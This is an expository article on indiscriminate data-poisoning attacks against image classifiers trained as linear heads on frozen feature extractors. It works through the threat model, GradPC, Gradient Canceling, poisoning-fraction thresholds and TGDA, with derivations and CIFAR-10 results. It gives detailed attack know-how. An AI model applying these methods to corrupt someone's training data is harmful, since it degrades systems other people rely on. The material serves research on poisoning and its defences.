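# Data poisoning against a fixed feature extractor: optimising images directly versus targeting features first

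## Training a classifier on a fixed feature extractor, and how its data can be poisoned

In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds or alters training samples so that the trained machine learning model makes errors it would not have made on clean data. The risk comes largely from collecting training images from the open web, where an attacker may only need to post an image and wait for a crawler to pick it up.

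Until recently, researchers who studied attacks on a classifier's overall accuracy assumed that the victim trains a whole neural network on the poisoned data. Many people who need a classifier instead take a network already trained on a large collection of images, keep its weights fixed, and train a single layer on top of it, which takes less computation. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) described this procedure as common in industry where data is limited, and it is still used. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a vision network with 7 billion parameters, kept it frozen by default in its experiments, and reported that strong performance did not depend on updating it. The classifiers in *DinoDental* (2026), a benchmark of the same network on dental images, are linear layers on the network's output.

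In this arrangement, every poisoned image passes through a fixed network before it can affect the classifier. In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2024) examine whether such images can still do damage.

### From pixels to class scores

The smaller of the two set-ups, used here as a running example, uses CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes (frogs, ships, airplanes and so on), with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so it is a list of 3,072 numbers. The space of all such lists is the input space. An attacker has to work in this space because people upload images and crawlers collect them.

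A feature extractor, or encoder, turns an image's pixel values into a new, usually shorter list of numbers. Here the extractor $f$ is a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network with 18 layers, which outputs 512 numbers. These numbers are the image's features, and the space of all such vectors is the feature space.

Nobody tells $f$ what a frog is. Lu and colleagues trained it with SimCLR, a method for learning from unlabelled images that comes from Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*. For each of the $N$ images in a batch, the procedure makes two altered copies by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. It sends all $2N$ copies through $f$ and then through a small extra network, which gives a vector $z$ for each copy. For two copies $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

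$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is cosine similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. The loss is small when $z_i$ points in nearly the same direction as $z_j$ and away from the copies of other images, hence the name contrastive learning. With a batch of 512, as in the running example, each copy has one partner and 1,022 strangers. When training ends, the small extra network goes and $f$ stays.

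Only the last step, training a linear head, uses the labels. For each class $k$, the head has a weight vector $w_k$ of length 512 and an offset $b_k$, and it gives the image $x$ the score $s_k = w_k \cdot f(x) + b_k$. Exponentiating the ten scores and dividing each exponential by the sum of all ten gives the probabilities $p_k$. Training adjusts the head to lower the average cross-entropy loss over the training set, where the loss for an image with label $y$ is $-\log p_y$. The head, written $\omega$, has 5,130 parameters (ten times 512 weights, plus ten offsets), compared with roughly eleven million in the ResNet-18.

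Since $f$ never changes, the builder could run every image through it once, then train the head using only the resulting 50,000 feature vectors and their labels. Two images with the same features and the same label have the same effect on $\omega$, however different they look to a person. To exploit this, an attacker must find an image that $f$ maps to the features they want.

### Two meanings of "fine-tuning"

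Papers on this subject use "fine-tuning" in conflicting ways. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) follows the usual convention, in which fine-tuning updates all the parameters of a pre-trained network and linear probing updates only the head. Lu and colleagues (2024) use "fine-tuning" for training the head alone, with $f$ frozen, on the same dataset used for pre-training. The extractor can shift in response to the poison only under the first usage, and this is the difference that matters most for poisoning.

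From here on, fine-tuning means that every weight can change. When the extractor $f$ is frozen, the same-dataset setting means that $f$ and the head learned from the same images, and the transfer setting means that $f$ learned from a different dataset. The running example uses the same-dataset setting, with $f$ trained on CIFAR-10 without labels and the head then trained on CIFAR-10 with labels. For the transfer setting, Lu and colleagues downloaded a larger network, a ResNet-50 with 2,048 features per image, which had already been pre-trained on the much bigger ImageNet dataset with another contrastive method (MoCo V3). They then trained a head on CIFAR-10 images enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels.

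The same-dataset setting is the less natural of the two because it assumes that the builder pre-trained on a clean CIFAR-10 and that the poison was added only afterwards, before the head was trained. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar criticism of several earlier attacks whose tests were described as transfer learning. In those tests, the pre-training data overlapped with the data for the later step, so in effect the attacker could tamper with the dataset only for the last few passes over it.

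### What the attacker wants and knows

In an indiscriminate attack, the attacker wants to lower the classifier's overall accuracy on test images. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) classifies these as availability attacks, since a classifier that is often wrong is of little use.

In a targeted attack, the attacker wants to change the prediction for one chosen test sample, for example so that a particular piece of malware is classified as harmless. The attacker also wants accuracy on all other samples to stay the same, so that the victim doesn't notice the attack.

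Unlearnable examples are training images that each carry a small perturbation meant to stop a model from learning anything useful from them. Their labels are unchanged. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) proposed them in *Unlearnable Examples* to protect people whose photographs end up in commercial training sets without their consent, so the "attacker" here is the owner of the data.

(Backdoor attacks, in which a model misreads any image that bears a chosen trigger pattern, require the attacker to alter images at test time as well. They are a separate subject.)

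Lu and colleagues (2024) focus on indiscriminate attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy. Their threat model, or what they assume the attacker knows and can do, gives the attacker the clean training data, the extractor with all its weights, and the procedure the victim will use to train the head. Knowing the weights is realistic if the victim downloaded them from a public page, and others in the field assume it too. In *SAGE* (2026), which presents a method for cleaning poisoned datasets, two of the attacks tested give the attacker the pre-trained extractor. Knowing the clean training data is a bigger assumption, and Shafahi and colleagues did without it in their targeted attack. But an indiscriminate attacker has to outweigh the clean data, which is much easier with access to it.

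In this threat model, the attacker can only add training samples and cannot alter the clean images. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) argue in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* that this is the more realistic case, because changing existing training data requires access to the victim's database.

The attacker cannot change the extractor either, and the victim is right to trust it. Other research drops that assumption. In *PoisonedEncoder* (2022), the attacker adds images to the encoder's unlabelled training data so that classifiers later built on the encoder misclassify chosen inputs. *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (2026) addresses poisoning in the automatically curated datasets used to train large vision models. Lu and colleagues set aside attacks on the extractor to study how much harm an attacker can do through the head's training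 data alone.

### Which poisoned images count

The attacker's budget is the poisoning fraction $\epsilon_d$, the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of clean ones. On CIFAR-10, $\epsilon_d = 0.03$ means 1,500 added images. At $\epsilon_d = 1$ the attacker adds 50,000, so half of the victim's training data is poison. The share of poison in the mixed data is $\epsilon_d/(1+\epsilon_d)$, which Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) write as $\lambda$ in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. For unlearnable examples, $\epsilon_d = \infty$ by convention, because the perturbed images replace the clean ones, leaving no clean samples to divide by. Schwarzschild and colleagues caution that percentages are not comparable between datasets of different sizes, so the number of poisoned images also matters.

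The poisoning in Lu and colleagues (2024) is clean-label in that the attacker alters only the image and keeps its original label. Shafahi and colleagues, who introduced the term, defined it more strictly, so that a poisoned frog should still look to an expert like a correctly labelled frog. An attacker who optimises a frog image until only coloured noise remains, and keeps the label "frog", meets the first definition but not the second. Schwarzschild and colleagues found visibly damaged images among those produced by published attacks that claimed to be clean-label.

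Excluding such images requires a constraint on the image itself. The constraint set, written $\Gamma$, contains the poisoned inputs that the attacker may use. The literature has at least three definitions of it, which are easy to confuse.

The loosest constraint is a valid pixel range. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but an attacker who optimises without limits can produce values far outside that range, which no such file could hold. Lu and colleagues enforce the range by clipping poisoned samples to the values found in clean ones, though an image of pure static would also satisfy this constraint.

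A stricter option is to require the poisoned image to be close to a particular clean image $b$. This can be a hard limit, such as a bound of 8/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm, which means that no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Huang and colleagues take a change of this size to be imperceptible. Another way is to add a penalty $\beta\|x-b\|_2^2$ to the objective the attacker minimises, as Shafahi and colleagues do. Lu and colleagues also use a squared-distance penalty. A penalty doesn't guarantee that the image stays close to $b$, because the attacker can still move far away if doing so lowers the rest of the objective by more than the penalty adds, and $\beta$ controls how much that is.

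People usually care about visual plausibility, meaning whether someone looking through the data would accept the picture with its label. No simple formula captures this, so researchers use pixel distance as a stand-in and then inspect the results by eye. An image within 8/255 of a clean frog will normally pass, but so would a different photograph of a frog, even though its pixels may be very far from those of the first. An attacker who has to stay near given clean images is therefore searching a smaller space than the set of all plausible images, and failing to find a poison there does not prove that no plausible poison exists.

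### The nested problem

Write $\mu$ for the clean training set, $\nu$ for the poisoned set, $\tilde\mu$ for a clean validation set drawn from the same distribution as $\mu$, and $l$ for the loss. The attacker's problem, as Lu and colleagues (2024) state it, is

$$\max_{\nu\in\Gamma}\; l(f(\tilde\mu);\omega_*) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \omega_*\in\arg\min_{\omega}\; l(f(\mu)+f(\nu);\omega).$$

The plus sign denotes pooling the two sets of features. The attacker picks images from the constraint set, and the defender then trains the head on clean and poisoned features together to get $\omega_*$. The attacker aims to maximise the loss of this retrained head on clean images. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits first and the other responds. It is not zero-sum, because the defender minimises a different loss, the one on the pooled data. For unlearnable examples, the term $f(\mu)$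 drops out of the defender's problem.

What makes this awkward is that $\nu$ does not appear in the quantity the attacker is trying to maximise. If the attacker holds the head still and asks how the validation loss changes when a poisoned pixel changes, the answer is exactly zero. The poison acts only by way of retraining, so a useful derivative has to follow the same route:

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial \nu} = \frac{\partial l}{\partial \omega_*}\cdot\frac{\partial \omega_*}{\partial f(\nu)}\cdot\frac{\partial f(\nu)}{\partial \nu}.$$

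The middle factor is how far the end point of a full training run moves when a poisoned feature moves, and finding it takes a lot of computation. Gradient Canceling avoids this by fixing a bad head in advance and looking for poison that would keep training at that head. The right factor comes from the frozen network, so the attacker can calculate it but can't change it.

With $f$ fixed, the defender trains the head by ordinary logistic regression on 512 features, and the cross-entropy loss is convex in $\omega$. Training therefore cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, so an attacker with full knowledge can predict the final $\omega$ quite well.

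Predictions of an attack's effect still need testing. Lu and colleagues complete the poisoned set, retrain the head for 100 passes over the clean and poisoned data together, using the same random seed for every attack, and then measure accuracy on the clean test images. The accuracy drop is the number of percentage points by which this result falls below the head's accuracy without poison, which is 89.71% in the same-dataset setting and 93.03% in the transfer setting. One point is 100 of the 10,000 test images, and random guessing would score about 10%. Unless they state otherwise, Lu and colleagues don't filter the data before retraining, so the drop measures the damage to a victim who trains on all the data they receive.

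## What poisoned features could do to the linear head

Suppose the attacker could insert feature vectors directly into the victim's training set. This isn't realistic, but it separates the question of whether a small set of feature vectors can ruin a linear head from the question of whether any acceptable image produces those vectors.

Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, distinguish attacks that try to increase the damage directly from model-targeted attacks, in which the attacker first picks a bad model and then looks for data that will lead training to it. They favour separating the two steps partly because direct gradient methods often get stuck in poor local optima.

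### Choosing a bad head

The simplest way to get a bad head is to damage a good one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, studied how far a trained network's performance can fall when its parameters change slightly, for example because of deteriorating hardware. Let $g$ be the gradient of the training loss at the trained parameters and $a$ the change made to them. For a small change, the loss rises by about $a\cdot g$. Among all changes of length $\epsilon$, the one that makes this product largest points along the gradient:

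$$\hat a = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \hat a\cdot g = \epsilon\|g\|_2 .$$

This is a single step of gradient ascent. Sun and colleagues also solve the problem for other limits. If no parameter may change by more than $\epsilon$, each one moves by exactly $\epsilon$ in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Later papers call the method GradPC, for gradient-based parameter corruption.

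A random change of the same length should do much less, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to $g$. Sun and colleagues tested this on a 34-layer ResNet that scored 94.3% on CIFAR-10. With changes of at most 0.001 per parameter, GradPC cut its accuracy to 36.1%, while random changes shifted it by less than 0.1 points.

The guarantee for GradPC covers small steps from a point where the gradient is clearly above zero, but a linear head trained to convergence has a gradient close to zero, and the attacker wants a large step. In a comparison on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues (2023) found that random corruption could do more harm than GradPC. With a relative change of 0.1 in the parameters of a logistic regression, random corruption lowered accuracy by 11.11 points and GradPC by 2.63. With a relative change of 1, the drops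 were 67.69 and 70.87 points. GradPC therefore doesn't reliably find the worst head at a given distance, though a bad one is enough for the attacker.

For the running example, Lu and colleagues (2024) use the clean features as the training set and take a single GradPC step from the clean head, with the size limit $\epsilon_w$ set to 1. (They define $\epsilon_w$ as the squared distance between the old and new parameters, whereas the 2023 paper describes it as a relative change.) Accuracy falls by 36.71 points, from 89.71% to 53.00%. GradPC overwrites the head directly, so no data has been poisoned yet, and an attacker with that much access would not need to poison any. The damaged head, $\hat\omega$, supplies the target parameters.

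### Cancelling the clean gradient

If the victim started training at $\hat\omega$ on clean features alone, the head would move away, because the clean loss has a non-zero gradient there. Gradient Canceling (GC) adds poisoned samples whose gradients offset the clean one. Write $g(\mu)$ for the average gradient over the clean samples and $g(\nu)$ for the average over the poisoned ones, both at $\hat\omega$. The attacker wants

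$$g(\mu) + \epsilon_d\, g(\nu) = 0 .$$

The loss is convex in the head's parameters, so a point with zero gradient is a global minimum. If the features span all 512 dimensions, that minimum is unique, except for changes to the head that leave every predicted probability the same. A victim who trains to convergence on the pooled data then gets the same predictions as $\hat\omega$, wherever training starts.

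The idea of choosing poison to make the gradient vanish is older than GC. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) used it in an attack later called the KKT attack, after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions for an optimum. Lu and colleagues (2023) extended it to any differentiable loss and changed the optimisation procedure.

GC begins by computing $g(\mu)$, which stays the same throughout. It then draws a random sample of clean training points as the initial poison. Their labels stay fixed, and the algorithm changes only the inputs $z_1, z_2, \ldots$, which here are feature vectors, to reduce

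$$\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,\big\|g(\mu)+\epsilon_d\, g(\nu)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The expression inside the norm is the residual, the part of the clean gradient that the poison has not yet cancelled. With $n$ clean samples, the derivative for poisoned point $j$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \frac1n\,\nabla_z\nabla_\omega\, l(z_j;\hat\omega)\,\big[g(\mu)+\epsilon_d\, g(\nu)\big].$$

For a linear head this has an explicit form. A point with features $z$ contributes the gradient $(p_k-y_k)z$ to the weights of class $k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Let $r_k$ be the residual for the weights of class $k$, $\rho_k$ the residual for its offset, $\hat w_k$ its target weights, and $a_k = r_k\cdot z_j+\rho_k$. Differentiating gives

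$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_j} = \frac1n\Big[\sum_k (p_k-y_k)\,r_k \;+\; \sum_k p_k\big(a_k-\bar a\big)\,\hat w_k\Big], \qquad \bar a=\sum_k p_k a_k .$$

The first sum accounts for the change in the vector that the head's errors on the point multiply, with those errors held fixed. The second accounts for how the errors change as the point moves. The algorithm moves each poisoned vector a step against this derivative, then repeats the calculation with the new residual. The head stays at $\hat\omega$ during the search, so the attacker does not have to retrain it.

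After each step, GC projects the poison onto the constraint set, replacing any inadmissible point with the nearest admissible one. If the inputs are pixel values between 0 and 1, a value of 1.3 becomes 1 and −0.2 becomes 0. In feature space, Lu and colleagues (2024) skip this projection, so a poisoned feature can take any value. They stop the search after 2,000 passes or once the objective falls below 1.

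GC may end with a residual well above zero for two reasons. First, the search can get stuck, because the objective is convex over distributions of poison but need not be convex in the positions of a fixed number of points. Second, it may be that no set of poison points of that size can cancel the gradient.

### How much poison a target needs

Lu and colleagues (2023) call a target reachable at a given poisoning fraction if some admissible set of poison makes the total gradient zero at that target. For two-class logistic regression, they find the exact fraction at which a target becomes reachable when the poison can take any value.

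Take labels $+1$ and $-1$ and a head with one weight vector $w$ and no offset. Multiplying each feature vector by its label gives $\tilde x$, and the head is right about a point when $w\cdot\tilde x>0$. The loss and its gradient are

$$\ell = \log\!\big(1+e^{-w\cdot\tilde x}\big), \qquad \nabla_w\ell = -\frac{\tilde x}{1+e^{\,w\cdot\tilde x}} .$$

Each point contributes $-t/(1+e^t)$ to the inner product of the gradient with $w$, where $t=w\cdot\tilde x$. This contribution grows without bound as $t$ becomes more negative, meaning that the target head is more badly wrong about the point. It also has a minimum, which occurs where $t/(1+e^t)$ is largest. Setting the derivative of $t/(1+e^t)$ to zero gives $(t-1)e^{t}=1$, or equivalently $(t-1)e^{t-1}=1/e$. Lambert's function $\mathcal{W}$ is defined by $\mathcal{W}(u)e^{\mathcal{W}(u)}=u$, so the solution is $t=1+\mathcal{W}(1/e)\approx1.28$.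 The minimum contribution is therefore $-(t-1)=-\mathcal{W}(1/e)\approx-0.28$.

So no poisoned point, wherever it lies, can contribute less than about −0.28. If the gradients cancel, then

$$\langle w,g(\mu)\rangle = -\epsilon_d\,\langle w,g(\nu)\rangle \le \epsilon_d\,\mathcal{W}(1/e),$$

which gives the threshold

$$\epsilon_d \;\ge\; \tau = \max\left\{\frac{\langle w,g(\mu)\rangle}{\mathcal{W}(1/e)},\,0\right\}.$$

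The numerator is the rate at which the clean loss rises as $w$ is scaled up, which makes the head more confident without changing its decisions. This rate is large for a head that is confidently wrong about many clean points. If the rate is zero or negative, there is no minimum fraction.

Lu and colleagues (2023) show that $\epsilon_d\ge\tau$ is also enough when the poison is unrestricted. They place all of it at $\tilde x=\alpha\, g(\mu)$, on the line through the clean gradient, which leaves one equation for the number $\alpha$ that has a solution exactly when $\epsilon_d\ge\tau$. This construction assumes that the attacker controls every coordinate. A head with an offset effectively has an extra feature that no poisoned sample can change, because it always equals 1 before the label multiplies it. For such a head, the argument shows only that $\epsilon_d\ge\tau$ is necessary.

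The threshold exists because the logistic loss flattens out for points that the head already classifies correctly. Squared-error regression has no such threshold, because its gradient can take any size in either direction. Any positive fraction of unrestricted poison is therefore enough, although the poison has to lie further out as the fraction shrinks.

Lu and colleagues (2023) checked the threshold on a two-dimensional dataset of 200 points, using target heads that misclassified every point. GC reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% once the fraction reached $\tau$, but failed to do so below it. Suya and colleagues had earlier derived a lower bound on the number of poisoned points for convex models by working out when some other model would have a lower total loss than the target. Computing that bound requires the largest possible gap in loss between two models at a single point. They could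 only approximate this gap for logistic regression, so they reported no bound for that type of model. Computing $\tau$ requires only the clean gradient at the target.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose every clean point is at $\tilde x=1$ and the target is $w=-0.1$, which misclassifies all of them. The gradient at each clean point is $-1/(1+e^{-0.1})\approx-0.525$, so its inner product with $w$ is about 0.0525. Dividing by 0.2785 gives a threshold of about 0.19. With 1,000 clean points, the attacker needs 189 poisoned ones.

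The best place for the poison is where $w\tilde x\approx1.28$, which means $\tilde x\approx-12.8$. A point there has a gradient of about $+2.785$, more than five times the size of a clean point's, so a small number of poisoned points can balance the clean data.

Suppose the victim discards anything outside $[-1,1]$. The strongest poison left is at $-1$, with a gradient of $1/(1+e^{0.1})\approx0.475$. To balance the gradient of 0.525 per clean point, the attacker now needs a fraction of about 1.11, or 1,106 poisoned points for 1,000 clean ones. The target, clean data and loss are unchanged, so the limit on size alone multiplies the poisoned data needed by almost six.

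| Position of the poison | Gradient of one poisoned point | Poisoning fraction needed |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.475 | 1.105 |
| −2 | 0.900 | 0.583 |
| −5 | 1.888 | 0.278 |
| −12.8 | 2.785 | 0.189 |
| −50 | 0.335 | 1.569 |

The last row shows that larger is not always better. At −50, the target head is already more than 99% confident in the right answer, so the point contributes very little gradient.

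Without a size limit, the attacker can get the same errors more cheaply by choosing a less confident target. Moving from $w=-0.1$ to $w=-0.01$ still misclassifies every clean point, but it reduces the threshold to about 0.018. The poison then has to sit near −128. With poison confined to $[-1,1]$, this saving all but disappears. The fraction needed for a negative $w$ is

$$\frac{1+e^{|w|}}{1+e^{-|w|}} = e^{|w|},$$

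which exceeds 1 however small $|w|$ is. An attacker whose poison can be no larger than the clean data must therefore outnumber it.

Both effects show up on MNIST, where Lu and colleagues (2023) applied logistic regression directly to the pixels, in effect training a linear head without an extractor. Halving the target parameters reduced the reported threshold from 1.15 to 0.54 and increased the accuracy drop at a 3% poisoning fraction from 22.97 to 44.11 points. Clipping the poison to the range of the clean data cut the accuracy drop at a 10% fraction from 63.83 to 26.77 points, and raising the fraction to 100% increased the clipped attack's drop only to 28.99. Real data are easier to attack than the example in one respect, because the clean samples' gradients do not all point in the same direction and partly cancel one another before any poison is added.

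### Ten classes and a fixed extractor

The CIFAR-10 head has ten weight vectors, and the poison must cancel the gradient of each. Lu and colleagues (2023) obtain a simpler test by taking the inner product of every class's weights with that class's gradient and adding up the results. For one point with class scores $h_k$, the total is $\sum_k h_k(p_k-y_k)$. With $c$ classes, its lowest possible value is $-\mathcal{W}((c-1)/e)$, which occurs when all the wrong classes have equal scores. A target is therefore reachable only if

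$$\epsilon_d \;\ge\; \tau(c) = \max\left\{\frac{\sum_k\langle \hat w_k, g_k(\mu)\rangle}{\mathcal{W}\big((c-1)/e\big)},\,0\right\}.$$

For ten classes the denominator is about 1.10, four times its value for two classes, so the same inner product gives a threshold a quarter as high. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because it adds many requirements into one number, and the sum can balance even when the gradients for individual classes do not.

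The number of distinct poisoned vectors also matters. For two classes, Koh and colleagues proved that an attacker can achieve any reachable result with just two distinct points, one per class, repeated as often as necessary, provided that the admissible points in each class form a convex set. Ten classes can require more distinct vectors. The gradient of a single sample, written as a features-by-classes matrix, has rank one, while the clean gradient can have rank up to nine (not ten, because the errors $p_k-y_k$ always add up to zero). Cancelling a gradient of rank nine takes at least nine different poisoned vectors, which is few compared with the 1,500 that a 3% fraction allows.

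A size limit gives a separate condition for the multiclass head. Suppose that no admissible feature vector, counting the constant feature for the offset, is longer than $B$. The error vector $p-y$ is never longer than $\sqrt2$, so one poisoned sample contributes a gradient of length at most $\sqrt2\,B$. Cancellation then requires

$$\epsilon_d \ge \frac{\|g(\mu)\|_2}{\sqrt2\,B}.$$

This condition is also necessary but not sufficient. It does show that an attacker with a small budget benefits from target parameters at which the clean gradients nearly cancel, or from poisoned features with much larger norms than ordinary ones.

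Lu and colleagues (2023) note that their results also hold for a fixed feature map if $f(x)$ replaces $x$. For two classes, the result that crossing the threshold is sufficient then requires an attacker who can supply any feature vector, as assumed here. If the attacker can use only features that come from admissible images, crossing the threshold is still necessary but may not be sufficient.

An attack that falls short of the threshold can still do damage, because the threshold concerns only whether training reaches the chosen parameters exactly, and a head that stops short of them can be nearly as inaccurate. In their ten-class experiments, Lu and colleagues (2023) report the two-class value $\tau(2)$ because they found it more indicative in practice than $\tau(c)$. For logistic regression on MNIST, $\tau(2)$ was 1.15, and the target head was 70.87 points less accurate than the clean one.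 A poisoning fraction of only 0.1 still lowered accuracy by 63.83 points, about 90% of the target's drop.

The threshold is still useful for choosing a target. Lu and colleagues (2023) suggest generating several damaged heads of different strengths and discarding those whose thresholds exceed the budget. They then run GC on the rest, keep the heads for which GC reduces the objective to less than a tenth of its starting value, and pick the head that does the most damage on validation data.

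### The results on CIFAR-10 features

In the same-dataset setting, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran GC on the features and retrained the head with the poisoned vectors added. GradPC adds no samples, so it has only one result.

| Method | Samples added | Test accuracy | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 89.71% | – |
| GradPC, overwriting the head | 0 | 53.00% | 36.71 |
| GC on features, 3% | 1,500 | 53.10% | 36.61 |
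| GC on features, 10% | 5,000 | 53.03% | 36.68 |
| GC on features, 50% | 25,000 | 54.09% | 35.62 |
| GC on features, 100% | 50,000 | 52.15% | 37.56 |

At a 3% poisoning fraction, poisoned features do almost the same damage as overwriting the head, with a difference of ten test images. The linear head therefore does very little to limit the damage. If poisoned images can't do as much at 3%, the difficulty must be in producing these features from pixels.

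Multiplying the budget by more than thirty changes the result by less than a point, and in no consistent direction. The attack at 50% is slightly weaker than the one at 3%, and the attack at 100% slightly exceeds its target. Lu and colleagues give no error bars for these runs, so differences this small are not worth interpreting.

The 36.61-point drop is a practical ceiling for staged attacks at a 3% poisoning fraction, given one choice of target. These attacks first compute poisoned features and then look for images to match, so one that matched the features and their labels perfectly would do this much damage. A different target might allow a larger drop, because a head with 53% accuracy is still far better than random guessing and Lu and colleagues (2024) report only one GradPC setting for this result.

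Poisoned features also did a lot of damage in earlier work with a different extractor. Suya and colleagues attacked logistic regression on 1,800 dog and fish photographs, each represented by 2,048 features from a pre-trained Inception-v3 network. Their attack repeatedly retrains the model and adds whichever point most increases the current model's loss relative to the target model's. It can choose labels as well as features, so it is less restricted than GC with fixed labels. Adding 62 points (3.4%) reduced accuracy from 98.5% to 89.0%, and adding 181 points (10%), aimed at a worse target model, reduced it to 72.5%. The KKT attack, also with 181 points, left accuracy at 99.5%, which Suya and colleagues attribute to its objective being very hard to optimise for logistic loss. So the choice of algorithm can determine whether an attack works even when the attacker sets the features directly.

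The CIFAR-10 results do not test the reachability theory. Lu and colleagues (2024) report no threshold for these heads, and similar accuracy is only indirect evidence that retraining reached the target parameters, since two different heads can both score 53%. Anyone with the target head and the clean features could easily check by computing the sum of inner products in $\tau(10)$. If 1,500 poisoned vectors did cancel the gradient exactly, that sum could be no more than about 0.033 (0.03 × 1.10).

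It is also unclear how unusual the poisoned features are. Lu and colleagues (2024) write that at a fraction of 3% they are "$4 \times 10^{-2}$ larger than the normal ones", and that at 20% and above they lie within the normal range. The first figure could mean 4% larger or larger by 0.04 in absolute terms. It could also be a misprint for $4\times10^2$, meaning 400 times larger, since the same paper writes "$100\times$ larger" about images. A small excess is more likely from the context, because the paper describes these features as a much milder change than GC makes when it optimises images without constraints, and later calls the perturbation in feature space relatively small. Lu and colleagues don't say how they measured the features' size.

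A vector's size is at best a weak test of whether a picture could produce it. All 512 numbers can fall within their usual ranges even if the extractor would never output that combination, and GC in feature space does not check for this.

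## Optimising poisoned images directly

An attacker who works with real images can't insert feature vectors and has to find pixels that have the same effect. The most direct approach is to apply an attack designed for ordinary training to the images, passing them through the frozen extractor. Lu and colleagues (2024) adapt two earlier attacks this way and call the results input-space attacks. One is GC, applied to pixels. The other, Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA), has no target head and tries to raise the victim's loss on clean images directly.

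### How TGDA gets a signal

The attacker wants to raise $l_1$, the loss on the clean validation features, while the victim minimises $l_2$, the loss on the pooled training features. The poison affects $l_1$ only through retraining, so the direct gradient of $l_1$ with respect to the poison is zero and plain gradient ascent doesn't work.

The attacker can avoid this by raising $l_2$ instead, since $l_2$ does contain the poison. The gradient is then non-zero, but it favours poison that is hard for the victim to fit, whether or not accuracy on clean images suffers. Lu's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild*, which collects the earlier papers on these attacks, found that giving the attacker and the victim different losses worked better.

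TGDA, which Lu, Kamath and Yu proposed in 2022, keeps the two losses separate and works out how the trained head would respond to a change in the poison. At the end of training, the gradient of $l_2$ with respect to the head is zero. If the attacker changes the poison by a small amount $d\nu$, the head has to move by some $d\omega$ that makes the gradient zero again:

$$H\,d\omega + C\,d\nu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\omega = -H^{-1}C\,d\nu .$$

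Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $l_2$ with respect to the head's parameters. $C$ is the matrix of mixed derivatives, which records how the gradient for each head parameter changes with each poisoned pixel. Combining this with the effect of the head on the validation loss gives the total derivative:

$$D_\nu l_1 = -\,C^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla_\omega l_1 .$$

The factor on the right is the direction in which changing the head would do the most harm per unit of length. The inverse Hessian accounts for how easily the head moves, since the same push shifts it further where the training loss is flat than where the loss curves steeply. $C^\top$ converts the result into changes to pixels.

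Suppose, for example, that a victim estimates the average of 99 clean numbers and one poisoned number $\nu$ by picking the $\omega$ that minimises half the sum of squared distances to all 100. Then $H=100$ and $C=-1$. If the attacker wants to push $\omega$ away from the validation average $m$, with $l_1=\tfrac12(\omega-m)^2$, the total derivative with respect to $\nu$ is $(\omega-m)/100$. The division by 100 reflects the fact that moving one of the 100 numbers by 1 moves their average by 0.01.

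In the example, the total derivative is zero when $\omega=m$, even though moving the poison in either direction would help the attacker. TGDA likewise starts the real attack with a total derivative close to zero, because a head trained on clean data is close to the minimum of the validation loss as well as the training loss.

The formula for the total derivative is exact only if the head has finished training. TGDA doesn't wait for that. It alternates between a step that moves the poison up the total derivative and a step that moves the head down its own training gradient:

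$$\nu \leftarrow \nu + \eta\, D_\nu l_1, \qquad \omega \leftarrow \omega - \eta\,\nabla_\omega l_2 .$$

By default, Lu takes 20 head steps for each attacker step, reasoning that a real victim trains to convergence. But in a comparison of step counts, many attacker steps with a single head step gave the strongest attacks. For the frozen extractor, Lu and colleagues (2024) run the procedure for 200 epochs.

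### What the inverse Hessian costs

If all eleven million weights of a ResNet-18 change, $H$ has about 121 trillion entries. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take nearly 500 terabytes, so TGDA never constructs it. Instead, TGDA finds $H^{-1}\nabla_\omega l_1$ with the conjugate gradient method, which solves a system of linear equations iteratively and needs only the product of $H$ with a vector at each step. Automatic differentiation computes that product in time proportional to the number of parameters. Even so, Lu says such calculations scale poorly to deeper models, and used eight GPUs for the CIFAR-10 experiments.

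Freezing the extractor removes most of this difficulty. $H$ now covers only the 5,130 parameters of the head and has about 26 million entries, which would fit in roughly 105 megabytes. $H$ has no inverse, because adding the same vector to all ten classes' weights changes no prediction. This does no harm in practice, since $\nabla_\omega l_1$ has no component in those directions and conjugate gradient never moves along them if it starts from zero. Running the extractor forwards and backwards on the poisoned images still takes a lot of computation.

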